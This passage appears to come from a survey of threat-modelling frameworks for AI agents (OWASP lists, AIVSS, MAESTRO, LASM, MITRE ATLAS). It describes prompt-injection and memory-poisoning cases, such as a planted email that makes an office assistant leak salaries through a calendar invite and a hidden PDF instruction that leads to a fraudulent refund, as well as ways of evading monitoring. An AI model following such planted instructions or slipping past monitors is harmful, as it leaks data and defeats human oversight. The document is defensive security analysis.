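The long-established principle of least privilege gives a program only the permissions its job requires. The Top 10 adds a principle of least agency. Shah's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* summarises this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* limits permissions as well as autonomy, which makes least privilege a part of least agency. A summary on DEV Community adds that companies should avoid agentic behaviour where they do not need it.

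The difference between least privilege and least agency matters when an agent needs its permissions. Suppose the employee with the office assistant works in payroll. Least privilege would leave the salary folder open because the job requires it, and the planted email could still make the assistant send out the salary data. Under least agency, the assistant could be limited to drafting invitations for the employee to send, or a fixed script could handle the calendar while the language model only suggests a date. Sotiropoulos draws a similar lesson from EchoLeak, in which Copilot leaked data using the victim's own permissions.

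The principle of least agency does not specify how much autonomy a task requires. The maker of a scheduling assistant could argue that sending invitations is the whole point of the product, and asking the employee to confirm each one adds to the excess of approval requests described in T10. Because autonomy comes from the combination of planning, tools and memory, limiting it requires someone who can see the whole agent. DEV Community's summary pairs least agency with strong observability, a clear view of what agents are doing, why, and with which tools. This restores some of the prominence that logging lost when T8 dropped out.

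### Separate lists for tool connections, skills and machine accounts

OWASP also publishes lists that each cover one part of an agent. The most relevant to tools is its Top 10 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its entries are labeled 2025, but the list was still in beta testing in November 2026. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, which compares a Microsoft toolkit with the list, treats it as version 0.1. The last column of this table again matches entries by their definitions.

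| Entry | Danger | Closest entry in the agent list |
|---|---|---|
| MCP01 Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Keys sit in code, model memory or logs, where an attacker can retrieve them | ASI03 |
| MCP02 Privilege escalation via scope creep | Temporary or loosely defined permissions grow over time | ASI03 |
| MCP03 Tool poisoning | An attacker alters a tool or its output to mislead the model | ASI04 |
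| MCP04 Supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | A compromised library changes the agent's behaviour or adds a backdoor | ASI04 |
| MCP05 Command injection and execution | The agent builds a command from untrusted text and runs it | ASI05 |
| MCP06 Prompt injection via contextual payloads | The model follows instructions hidden in content | ASI01 |
| MCP07 Insufficient authentication and authorization | A server, tool or agent fails to check who is asking or what they may do | ASI03 |
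| MCP08 Lack of audit and telemetry | Thin records hamper an investigation | None |
| MCP09 Shadow MCP servers | Staff run unapproved servers, often with default passwords | None |
| MCP10 Context injection and over-sharing | Information from one task, user or agent reaches another | ASI06 |

The MCP list gives engineers who run tool servers more detail than the agent Top 10. The agent Top 10 covers identity and privilege in one entry, while the MCP list separates leaked keys, permissions that have grown, and checks that were never built, each of which needs a different repair. The MCP list also usefully adds shadow servers, which someone sets up without telling anyone, because a team working from an architecture diagram would miss them.

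OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for non-human identities covers the accounts, keys and tokens that agents and other programs use. AIVSS cites the list's fourth entry, on insecure authentication, among the references for tool misuse. Another OWASP list covers agent skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work.

Akto warns that the lists overlap and that none is a complete checklist. Prompt injection, for example, appears in the language model list, in the agent list as goal hijack and again as MCP06, so a company that adopts all three has to work out whether it has one problem or three. *OWASP MCP Top 10*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, says the numbering and wording of the beta list can still change, so a company that builds its controls around it may have to redo them. Rubinlake adds that independent scanning found the MCP categories a poor fit for actual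 MCP servers. This may be because eight of the ten entries in the table restate more general agent risks.

Separate lists can also miss attacks that use several components. The office assistant's mail tool and calendar tool might each pass a review against the MCP list, but the salary leak requires both, because one brings in the attacker's text and the other sends the data out. AIVSS tells assessors to look for such interactions because combinations of agents, tools and workflows can create risks that assessors would not see by evaluating each component alone.

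### Scoring a vulnerability with AIVSS

To decide how urgently to fix a flaw in ordinary software, teams usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the flaw from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage would follow. AIVSS takes the CVSS score as a minimum and adds to it based on features of the agent. Huang (2026) announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

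OWASP justifies the addition with an example. A database flaw in a passive reporting tool is dangerous, but the same flaw is much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor. The calculation has two steps:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten properties ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The properties describe the agent, and each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, and the total of the property scores determines how much. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the company has validated. The default is 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1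 for the mitigation factor.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker slowly shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until the assistant gives inaccurate answers, without alerting its monitoring software. The attack takes skill and does limited damage, so its CVSS score is 2.1.

| Property | What earns a full point | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in critical systems without human sign-off | 0.5 |
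| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles while running | 0 |
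| Multi-agent | It works within a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The properties add up to 6.5. The CVSS score of 2.1 is 7.9 below the maximum of 10, and 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 gives an uplift of 4.98. Adding this to the CVSS score gives 7.08, so the final score with no mitigation is 7.1. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so the flaw moves from Low to High (7.0 to 8.9).

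OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, since patching the underlying flaw would barely change the score. Applying least agency lowers the score more. If this assistant kept its memory only for a single session, it would score 6.7, which is Medium.

The score depends heavily on judgement, though. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the attack changes its goal. But OWASP's rubric gives a full point only to agents that can alter tools, control flow or code, and half a point to those that can change only their prompts or configuration. Half a point seems more accurate here, and would also bring the score down to 6.7. OWASP warns against averaging scores or giving much weight to differences within a band, but in this example half a point moves the flaw into a different band.

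The ten properties have little effect on flaws with very high CVSS scores. They can add at most 0.6 to a score of 9.4, whereas a claim of strong mitigation cuts the total by a third. That reduces even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw that a company rates as strongly mitigated can reach High. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report their experience.

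All ten of OWASP's examples, which assume no mitigation, score High or Critical. Ranking them by score doesn't show which risks matter most. Goal manipulation has the lowest score, and OWASP also places it last in a list that it says runs from most to least severe, as assessed by experts. Yet contributors OWASP surveyed in December 2025 ranked goal manipulation close behind their top concern, access control violations. An AIVSS score applies to one flaw in one deployment, so goal manipulation in a different agent, one with access to payments, could score far higher.

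OWASP says the Top 10 is largely based on the AIVSS risks and cautions against treating it as independent validation of them.

### The Agent Control Standard and the new builders' guide

Companies that use the lists and scores still have to build their own controls. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks, which are points where outside software can intervene, and how safety policies work through them while the agent runs. If two agent frameworks both support the standard, a company could write a rule for one, such as blocking calendar invitations to outside addresses, and reuse it in the other.

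ACS began outside OWASP. According to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* by Pillar Security, a contributor, version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026 to fill a gap left by MCP and A2A, which standardised only how agents communicate. Pillar Security describes optional layers that include a live inventory of components and a record of where data came from and went. That record could help with the salary leak, because it would follow the data from the folder to the invitation instead of checking each tool separately.

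Business Wire reports that no single company owns the specification, although two employees of the security firm Zenity were coordinating it at launch. One of them, Michael Bargury, also co-leads AIVSS and sits on the expert board that reviews OWASP's agent work. The other, Rock Lambros, is on the core team for that work. The same small group of people is therefore involved in much of OWASP's guidance on finding, scoring and controlling agent risks.

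The latest addition, from November, is *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, OWASP's guide for developers, security architects and defenders. It covers work on an agent from design through deployment and includes assurance testing, which helps a team judge whether it did a good enough job, the last threat modelling question.

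## Sorting by layer in MAESTRO and academic models

OWASP's component lists mostly leave out the systems and data an agent depends on, such as the servers it runs on, the data that trained its model and the software that monitors it. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) covers these by sorting threats into architectural layers, from the language model up to the marketplaces where agents deal with each other. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced it on the Cloud Security Alliance's site on 6 February 2025, eleven days before OWASP published its catalogue.

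Huang argues that an analyst using older methods such as STRIDE might never consider that several trading agents could manipulate a market together, or that someone could poison the data a model learns from.

### The seven layers

| Layer | What it contains | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model or other AI model | A hidden trigger makes the model behave maliciously |
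| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the pipelines that search them | An attacker inserts malicious content into a search pipeline |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits that developers use to build agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, networks and cloud services | An attacker alters the scripts that set up the servers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Sensitive data leaks through a monitoring dashboard |
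| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI agent that guards the system |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and each other | Fake reviews promote a malicious agent |

The same attack can appear on several layers. Huang lists denial of service on layers 2, 3, 4 and 5, whereas OWASP has one entry for it (T4). The repetition makes the list longer, but the people who run the database and those who run the monitoring software each get a version that applies to their work.

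The seven threats listed under Layer 6 all concern AI agents that do security work. Huang describes the layer as a vertical one that cuts across the rest, which suggests that it would also cover passwords, permissions and privacy rules. But a company that protects its office assistant with ordinary access rules would find nothing about those rules in the list.

Layer 7 has thirteen threats, more than any other layer. They include tool misuse, goal manipulation and untraceable actions, as well as fake reviews and rigged prices. The planted email that makes the office assistant leak salaries would fall under at least two of them. The list is mostly about marketplaces, and the engineer responsible for the calendar tool would have to pick out the relevant entries.

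### The procedure and the cross-layer threats

Huang sets out six steps:

1. Divide the system among the seven layers, and describe what each agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with.
2. Go through the threats listed for each layer and adapt them to the system.
3. Look for threats that cross layers.
4. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact.
5. Plan controls for the most serious threats.
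6. Put the controls in place, monitor the system and update the analysis as it changes.

An online playbook based on OWASP's later guide describes a longer, ten-phase version of the process on its page *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*. The phases begin with the system's business value and include separate analyses of likely attackers and of where sensitive data travels.

The third step has its own category of threats, of which Huang names five kinds: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using one compromised system to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and corrupted goals that spread from agent to agent. In one example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure on layer 4 and uses that access to plant false data on layer 2, which corrupts the model on layer 1 at its next update.

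The salary leak is also a cross-layer threat. The email arrives as data (layer 2), the model follows the hidden instruction (layer 1), and the framework runs the calendar tool (layer 3), which sends the invitation to someone outside the company (layer 7). A team that reviewed each part alone could miss the leak, as it could with OWASP's single-component lists.

Huang offers the five kinds of cross-layer threat as prompts but gives no method for searching the combinations of layers for such chains. Seven layers make 21 pairs, and an attack can involve more than two layers. The cross-layer category also overlaps with the lists for individual layers, since supply chain attacks appear on layer 3 and lateral movement on layer 4.

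### OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems

OWASP did not use MAESTRO in its catalogue, but two months later it combined the two in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). The guide, dated 23 April, applies the catalogue's threats to systems with several agents. The playbook's *Overview* describes MAESTRO as a complement to OWASP's threat list, and as probably excessive for a single language model call with no tools or memory.

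In the combined method, an analyst takes each layer in turn, checks which of the known threats, T1 to T15, could occur there, and then looks for threats missing from the list. *Navigating the Labyrinth*, a summary of the guide, adds four properties of agents to consider on every layer: unpredictable output, autonomy, identity management, and communication between agents.

The guide applies this to three systems: an agent that processes expense claims, a framework for agents that trade on blockchains (ElizaOS), and the Model Context Protocol. The playbook's *Case Studies* page summarises the results. In one scenario, a company updates its expense policy but forgets to update the document store's index, so the agent keeps applying the old rules. OWASP's entry for memory poisoning (T1) would not cover this, because nobody planted false data. An analyst who examines the whole data layer has more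 reason to ask how the store is kept up to date.

*Case Studies* rates a different expense-claim failure as the most dangerous. The model makes up a rule, the document search returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim. A flat list would partly cover this, since T5 includes falsehoods that spread through memory and tools. The layered analysis adds detail about where the company could intervene, by checking the model's statement, the relevance of the passage or the approval itself. All the cases are plausible scenarios rather than real incidents, so they cannot show how often such chains of errors happen.

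The combination has also created a numbering problem. The playbook numbers the extra threats T16 to T47, skipping two. Its T17 is the outdated expense policy, but T17 in OWASP's December 2025 catalogue is supply chain compromise. According to the playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* page, the higher numbers are the playbook's own and have no official status, although *Case Studies* credits its findings to OWASP's guide. Anyone who cites a number above T15 therefore needs to say which document it comes from.

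In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose seventeen more classes of threat, of which they judge that the guide covers seven partly and ten not at all. In one, as in the telephone game, each agent passes on a slightly different version of the task until the last agent does something nobody requested. In another, a security filter removes part of a message, and the shortened query makes a database return wrong or sensitive data. These failures are hard to assign to any layer because they arise from interactions between working components.

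Some of the gaps look smaller than Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest. For example, they write that the framework does not treat flawed benchmarks as a target for attack, but Huang had listed rigged benchmarks on layer 5.

### The Agent2Agent protocol, layer by layer

A week after the guide came out, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, published a full worked analysis. Under the A2A protocol, an agent learns about another from its Agent Card, a public file that gives the other agent's skills, address and login requirements. It then sends a task and receives progress reports or a finished result. Huang and Habler found fourteen threats:

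| Layer | Threats |
|---|---|
| 1 | Input that makes the model write harmful messages; copying the model through repeated queries |
| 2 | Malicious content in messages; accidental disclosure of sensitive data |
| 3 | Impersonating an agent; injecting content into messages; forcing the use of an older protocol version; running a fake server in a trusted company's name |
| 4 | Flooding the servers with requests |
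| 5 | Altering or deleting logs |
| 6 | Stealing credentials; mishandling personal data; exceeding delegated authority |
| 7 | Using a compromised agent to attack others |

At the time, OWASP's flat list had no entry for forcing two agents to use an older, weaker version of their protocol. The layered method made this threat easier to notice because analysts examine the protocol separately at layer 3. OWASP filled the gap in December by adding T16, on protocol abuse. The list also omitted model copying, but that was a matter of scope, since attackers can copy models that are not part of any agent.

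Malicious message content appears on layers 1, 2 and 3. Huang and Habler recommend input validation on all three, along with checking the model's output on layer 1, recording where data came from on layer 2 and signing messages on layer 3. A signature proves who sent a message, but a compromised agent can sign a malicious one, so the other two controls are still useful. Listing the attack three times is justified here, although it makes the total of fourteen look more comprehensive than it is.

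The layers divide identity threats less helpfully, with impersonation on layer 3 and credential theft on layer 6, even though stealing credentials is one way to impersonate an agent. The two cross-layer examples also add little, because each joins two threats already in the layer lists. In one, an attacker uses stolen credentials to send malicious messages. In the other, a malicious message makes an agent leak data.

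Huang and Habler worked from the protocol's design and did not attack a running system. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built an agent that monitors network traffic and used MAESTRO to assess ten threats to it. They rated each threat's likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation from 1 to 3 and multiplied the ratings. Only resource exhaustion scored the maximum of 27. When they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second, the agent's dashboard slowed from an update every seven or eight seconds to one about every thirteen.

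The test confirmed that flooding the agent impairs it, but flooding would also slow down a monitoring program with no AI, so the test is weak evidence that the layers helped. The paper's two tables also give different primary layers for four of the ten threats. Memory manipulation is on layer 1 in one table and layer 3 in the other, while the recommended control, memory isolation, is on layer 2, so a manager could read the paper as making any of three teams responsible for protecting the agent's memory.

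### The Layered Attack Surface Model

The Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM) adds time to the layers. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, measures how long an attack waits between the moment someone plants it and the moment it does harm. There are four time scales:

- **Instantaneous:** the harm happens during the same call to the model.
- **Within a session:** the attack persists over several turns and takes effect before the session ends.
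- **Across sessions:** the agent stores the attacker's content in memory and acts on it in a later session.
- **Outside the session structure:** the attack is a trigger hidden in the model's weights, or there is no planted content at all and harmful behaviour builds up gradually.

Chu illustrates the third time scale with a customer-support agent. A customer submits a ticket with a PDF receipt containing tiny text that instructs the agent to remember that one user's refunds above $500 need no verification. Six weeks later, the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs show a routine ticket in the first session and a routine refund in the second. An investigator would have to connect what the agent stored in one session with what it recalled in the other to discover the attack. OWASP's entry on memory poisoning describes the same kind of attack, but a designer can also learn from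 the time scale that monitoring one session at a time will fail.

To see which threats researchers had studied, Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026 and narrowed 1,634 records to 116 papers. Each paper went into one or more cells of a grid with seven layers and four time scales, making 144 assignments. One person did all the sorting, and no second coder checked it.

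| Layer | Instant | Within a session | Across sessions | Outside sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation (the model) | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 2. Cognitive (planning and reasoning) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| 3. Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| 4. Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 5. Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 6. Ecosystem (outside packages and tool servers) | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
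| 7. Governance (logs and accountability) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 144 |

The six cells where the top three layers meet the two slowest time scales hold 9 of the 144 assignments, or 6.3%. Chu considers this the central gap in the research because these cells contain the most severe threats.

The shortage of research on slow attacks against the top three layers is about what one would expect, given that researchers have paid less attention to both the upper layers and slow attacks overall. The top three layers have 38 of the 144 assignments, and the two slowest time scales have 39. The six cells where they overlap hold 9 assignments, and would hold about 10 (38 × 39 ÷ 144) if a paper's layer had no connection with its time scale.

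The selection and sorting rules also affected the count in opposite directions. Chu included 26 recent papers with few citations because they addressed thinly covered areas, which would tend to raise the corner's count. But Chu assigned papers that could fit several cells to the lower layer and the faster time scale, which would tend to reduce it. The corner's share stayed below 9% in Chu's own robustness checks, so the shortage probably does not depend on a few doubtful decisions.

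The claim about severity has less support. Chu names covert collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory and misaligned agents as the severe threats in the corner, but corruption of long-term memory belongs to layer 3, which is outside the corner.

Seven of the survey's 28 cells contain no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of those seven. Since the survey includes only 18 papers on defences and leaves out most industry work, companies may already have defences for some of the seven. No benchmark in the survey tests either of the two slowest time scales, so developers have no common way to measure whether their defences against slow attacks are improving.

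The last finding is that all the attacks on tool execution have the same root cause, which Chu calls principal trust inversion. The agent treats what its tools return as authoritative, although outside content should have the least authority. This describes the planted email well, but it does not fit the junior employee who gets the salary data by asking the office assistant. No tool has returned anything misleading in that case, so labelling tool output as untrusted would not solve the problem.

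### The case against sorting by attack type

Chu objects to lists that sort threats by type of attack, such as injection, jailbreaking or poisoning, because attacks of the same type can require different defences. For example, "adversarial input" could mean a string of characters optimised to confuse the model or a false document in the agent's memory. Developers can train the model to resist the first, but they need to control what enters the memory to prevent the second.

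Chu supports this with two real incidents that were both labeled "insecure plugin design" under OWASP's list for language models. In one, a malicious tool server secretly copied emails to an attacker. In the other, a project file made GitHub Copilot run the attacker's code. LASM places the first on the ecosystem layer, where the control is to verify components before installing them, and the second on the tool layer, where the control is to isolate what tools return. Verifying components would not have prevented the second attack.

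This is a good argument against using a broad label to choose a control. But the label comes from an older version of OWASP's list, and the seventh entry in the 2025 version covers leaked system prompts. OWASP's agent catalogue would also classify the two incidents separately, as supply chain compromise (T17) and unexpected code execution (T11). The criticism therefore applies much more to the language model list than to the component catalogue. A list by attack type can also be detailed enough to include a different control for each variant, though a designer would not find the right one from its headings.

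### What the theorem assumes

Chu turns the point about controls into what the survey calls a non-transferability theorem. Each layer has its own representation, meaning the kind of data in which attacks on that layer take place. For the model it is the trained weights and the tokens the model reads, for memory it is stored entries, and for tools it is the results they return. The theorem has three conditions:

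- The representations of layers *i* and *j* have nothing in common.
- The control reads only the representation of layer *i*.
- The attack places its payload only in the representation of layer *j*.

Under these conditions, adding the control does not change the probability of detecting or blocking the attack. The payload changes nothing that the control reads, so the control receives the same input with or without an attack and cannot respond differently.

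The survey's abstract states more simply that a control on one layer cannot detect an attack "localized" on another. This claim depends on what "localized" means. In the refund fraud, the false instruction waits in memory, so the attack seems to be localised there. But the instruction arrived in a PDF, which a scanner for incoming files could have caught, and the attack ended in a refund, which the company could have blocked by requiring a person to approve any payment above $500. That rule checks only tool calls, not memory.

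The proof therefore needs a stronger condition than the one stated: both the payload and all its effects must be confined to one layer. An attack confined to memory in this way could not cause a refund to be paid. Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks often span several layers and traces three examples, each of which crosses at least two boundaries. The theorem applies at most to single stages of such attacks. For example, a filter on tool results cannot detect the false instruction while it is in memory.

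The first condition is also doubtful for agents that work mainly with text. The same sentence can be a tool result, then a memory entry, then part of the model's reasoning, and one text scanner could check it at all three points. Chu replies that the layers are analytical and need not be physically separate, and that most deployed controls do read only one kind of data. A filter on the chat box, for instance, doesn't check the email that a tool fetches later. Even if the theorem is narrow, designers should still follow the practical advice to work out which data each control reads and which routes avoid it.

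### How layers differ from components

A layered model can show how an agent's components depend on each other, which a catalogue that only lists memory next to tools does not. In the standard model of computer networks, which Chu takes as a precedent, each layer relies on the one below, so a fault at the bottom puts every layer above it in doubt. The playbook's *Agentic Risk Factors* page describes a similar sequence in an agent, where a change in the model's output changes the document search, then the tool call and finally the audit trail.

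The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a program that scans code for security flaws. For each finding, TITO identifies which layer the behaviour starts on, what feeds into it and what it can trigger. It can then report dangers that exist only because a language model is present, such as prompt text determining which part of a program runs next.

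The layer numbers don't reliably show which components depend on which. In MAESTRO, the model is on layer 1 but runs on the servers of layer 4, and the attacker in Huang's example moves from layer 4 to layer 2 to layer 1. In LASM, the ecosystem surrounds the five layers below it, and governance spans the whole stack. A team still has to draw its own system's data flows to find the dependencies.

The schemes also place the same threats differently:

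| Threat | OWASP's catalogue | MAESTRO | LASM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry in the agent's memory | Memory | Data operations (2) | Memory (3) |
| Manipulated goal | Planning | Agent ecosystem (7) | Cognitive (2) |
| Misused tool | Tools | Agent ecosystem (7) | Tool execution (4) |
| Compromised library | Tools | Agent frameworks (3) and cross-layer | Ecosystem (6) |
| Impersonated agent | Authentication | Agent ecosystem (7) | Coordination (5) |
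| Untraceable actions | Planning | Agent ecosystem (7) | Governance (7) |

Although LASM uses layers, it is closer to OWASP's catalogue than to MAESTRO, because its memory, tool and cognitive layers are essentially numbered components. MAESTRO divides the technology a company runs into layers, which probably suits a large organisation with separate teams for data, cloud servers and monitoring. It lists threats for those teams that they would not find by answering OWASP's six questions, such as a tampered server script. It helps the agent's developers less, because it puts so many of their problems on layer 7.

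Neither stack has a layer for people, whereas OWASP's catalogue devotes one of its six questions to them. Huang's original lists do not mention reviewers who face too many approval requests. According to *Navigating the Labyrinth*, OWASP's combined guide puts the points where people supervise an agent on layer 5, with logging and monitoring. The reviewer who approves the fraudulent expense claim would therefore fall under that layer.

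## Sorting by attack step or by unsafe interaction

Sorting threats by component or layer shows which part of a system each threat concerns, but not when it arises in an attack or which actions become dangerous in combination. MITRE's ATLAS addresses timing by grouping attacks by the attacker's goal at each stage. System-theoretic analysis, a method from safety engineering, addresses dangerous combinations by examining which actions are unsafe in particular circumstances, even when every part of the system works correctly.

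### Tactics and techniques in ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) dates from 2020 and follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's purpose, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. In version 2026.07, MITRE (2026) lists sixteen tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, including reconnaissance, initial access, persistence (keeping access after a restart or a change of password), exfiltration (getting data out) and impact (such as destroying data). The other two are specific to AI. They are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a similar model to practise on.

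In ATLAS, the salary leak could begin before the planted email. The attacker writes to the company and checks the reply for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox (active scanning). The attacker then composes the instruction (prompt crafting), hides it in white text (prompt obfuscation) and emails it (prompt infiltration via a public-facing application). The assistant searches the salary folder (a form of collection) and sends the calendar invitation (exfiltration). OWASP's agent catalogue has no entry for the scanning, although a company could make it harder by keeping such signs out of the assistant's replies.

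MITRE tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to and labels it with the strength of the evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A feasible technique has worked in a research setting, a demonstrated one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a realized one has featured in a real attack. The techniques that MITRE tags as applying only to agents include these:

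| Technique | What the attacker does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discover AI agent configuration | Finds out which tools, data sources and triggers an agent has | Demonstrated |
| Credentials from AI agent configuration | Takes keys from an agent's settings files | Demonstrated |
| AI agent tool credential harvesting | Has the agent search documents, code or notes for passwords | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI agent configuration | Changes the settings of every agent that shares a file | Demonstrated |
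| AI agent tool invocation | Uses the agent to operate tools that the attacker cannot reach directly | Demonstrated |
| AI agent tool poisoning | Puts malicious content or behaviour into a tool's description, code or responses | Realized |
| AI agent tool data poisoning | Plants content in a source that an honest tool then retrieves | Feasible |
| AI agent clickbait | Designs a web page that lures a browsing agent into clicking a button or copying code | Demonstrated |
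| AI agent (for command and control) | Has the victim's own agent fetch and carry out commands | Demonstrated |
| Deploy AI agent | Launches a new agent inside the victim's systems | Realized |
| Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Sends data out through a tool, such as email | Realized |
| Data destruction via AI agent tool invocation | Deletes data through a tool | Realized |

Memory poisoning is missing from this table because MITRE tags it as applying to chatbots as well as agents. A team that filtered ATLAS for agent-only techniques would overlook one of the main threats in OWASP's catalogue.

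ATLAS is more precise than OWASP about tools. It distinguishes a poisoned tool from a legitimate tool that retrieves poisoned data, and it divides poisoned tools by whether the malicious part is in the description, the code or the responses. A malicious email tool could blind-copy every message to an attacker without influencing the language model, so a filter for planted instructions would not detect it.

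ATLAS began covering agents fairly recently. Zenity, the security firm whose employees coordinated the Agent Control Standard, worked with MITRE to add fourteen agent techniques and sub-techniques, beginning with context poisoning. Some of the same people therefore worked on both ATLAS's and OWASP's agent material. ATT&CK has also started to cover AI, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques in its October release.

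### The case for following the attack

Following an attack step by step can reveal a weakness that a review of each component would miss. Some agents disable certain tools while they process text from an untrusted source. ATLAS describes an attack on this defence in which planted text instructs the agent to wait for the user's next message before acting. The restriction works while the agent processes the text, but by the next message the agent may have its tools back, with the instruction still in the conversation. The rule that a model's privileges should drop while it reads untrusted text has the same gap if the privileges return too early.

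Attack sequences also help defenders choose where to intervene. In February, MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. It matched the attacks to ATLAS techniques, mapped the order of the steps, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a step that many attacks share should help more than blocking one that an attacker can easily replace.

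Defenders can also rehearse the steps of an attack. MITRE (2026) describes work on emulating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, and the code lets a team choose which model to test. A security team could run the planted-email attack against its own assistant to see which step, if any, triggers an alarm in its monitoring software.

MITRE's evidence labels help readers judge how seriously to take an entry. Readers of OWASP's Top 10 have to consult other documents to learn which threats have known cases. MITRE labels four of the twelve techniques in the table as used by attackers in real incidents. Much of the agent material in ATLAS comes from researchers instead. Including it is probably sensible, because a catalogue limited to real attacks couldn't warn readers about a new technique until someone had been attacked with it.

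Knowing the stages of an attack helps less when an agent passes through most of them in a single run. An intruder who breaks into a network by hand may need days to find the valuable files, so defenders who notice the break-in have time to prepare for the next step. In the salary leak, everything after the email arrives could take seconds. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The stages are still useful for planning automatic defences, but a human analyst has little time to act on a warning.

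ATLAS also defines each tactic by an adversary's aim, so it has no natural place for an assistant that leaks the salaries by mistake. A technique can serve several aims, so it may not fit under a single tactic. Jailbreaking, for example, can help an attacker evade safeguards, gain privileges or control an agent remotely.

### The guidance from six national agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC wrote with five partner agencies, recommends ATLAS and OWASP's material for threat modelling. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced the guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance also sorts risks into five families of its own and gives a scenario for each.

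| Family | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks made at start-up, so an attacker who compromises its scheduling component can reach customer accounts and then billing |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs at a malicious insider's request |
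| Structure | A small flaw in how agents hand over work leads to endless replanning, overload, false outputs and the use of a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Several agents together produce a wrong payment or record, and nobody can establish which decision caused it |

The families mostly describe how a danger arises, and only the structural family has subdivisions for components such as tools, data and communication. This gives more prominence to problems that a component list tends to spread across components. Accountability, for instance, is its own family, whereas OWASP's catalogue puts untraceable actions under planning.

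The families overlap, though. The patching agent has far more access than it needs, and the insider uses it as a confused deputy, so the scenario would fit just as well under privilege, where the guidance discusses confused deputies.

The agencies call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents because security risks often come from interactions between components. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), its security extension STPA-Sec, and Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). Analysts can use STPA and STPA-Sec on a system that is still being designed or already in use. After an incident, they can use CAST to look for causes across the whole system.

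The guidance also warns that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models concentrate on weaknesses of the models and may miss attacks unique to agents. This warning was partly out of date when published, since ATLAS had included agent techniques since the previous autumn and the guidance includes OWASP's Top 10 for agents in its reading list. The objection that separate entries miss interactions is stronger, because adding entries does not fully answer it.

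### How STPA works

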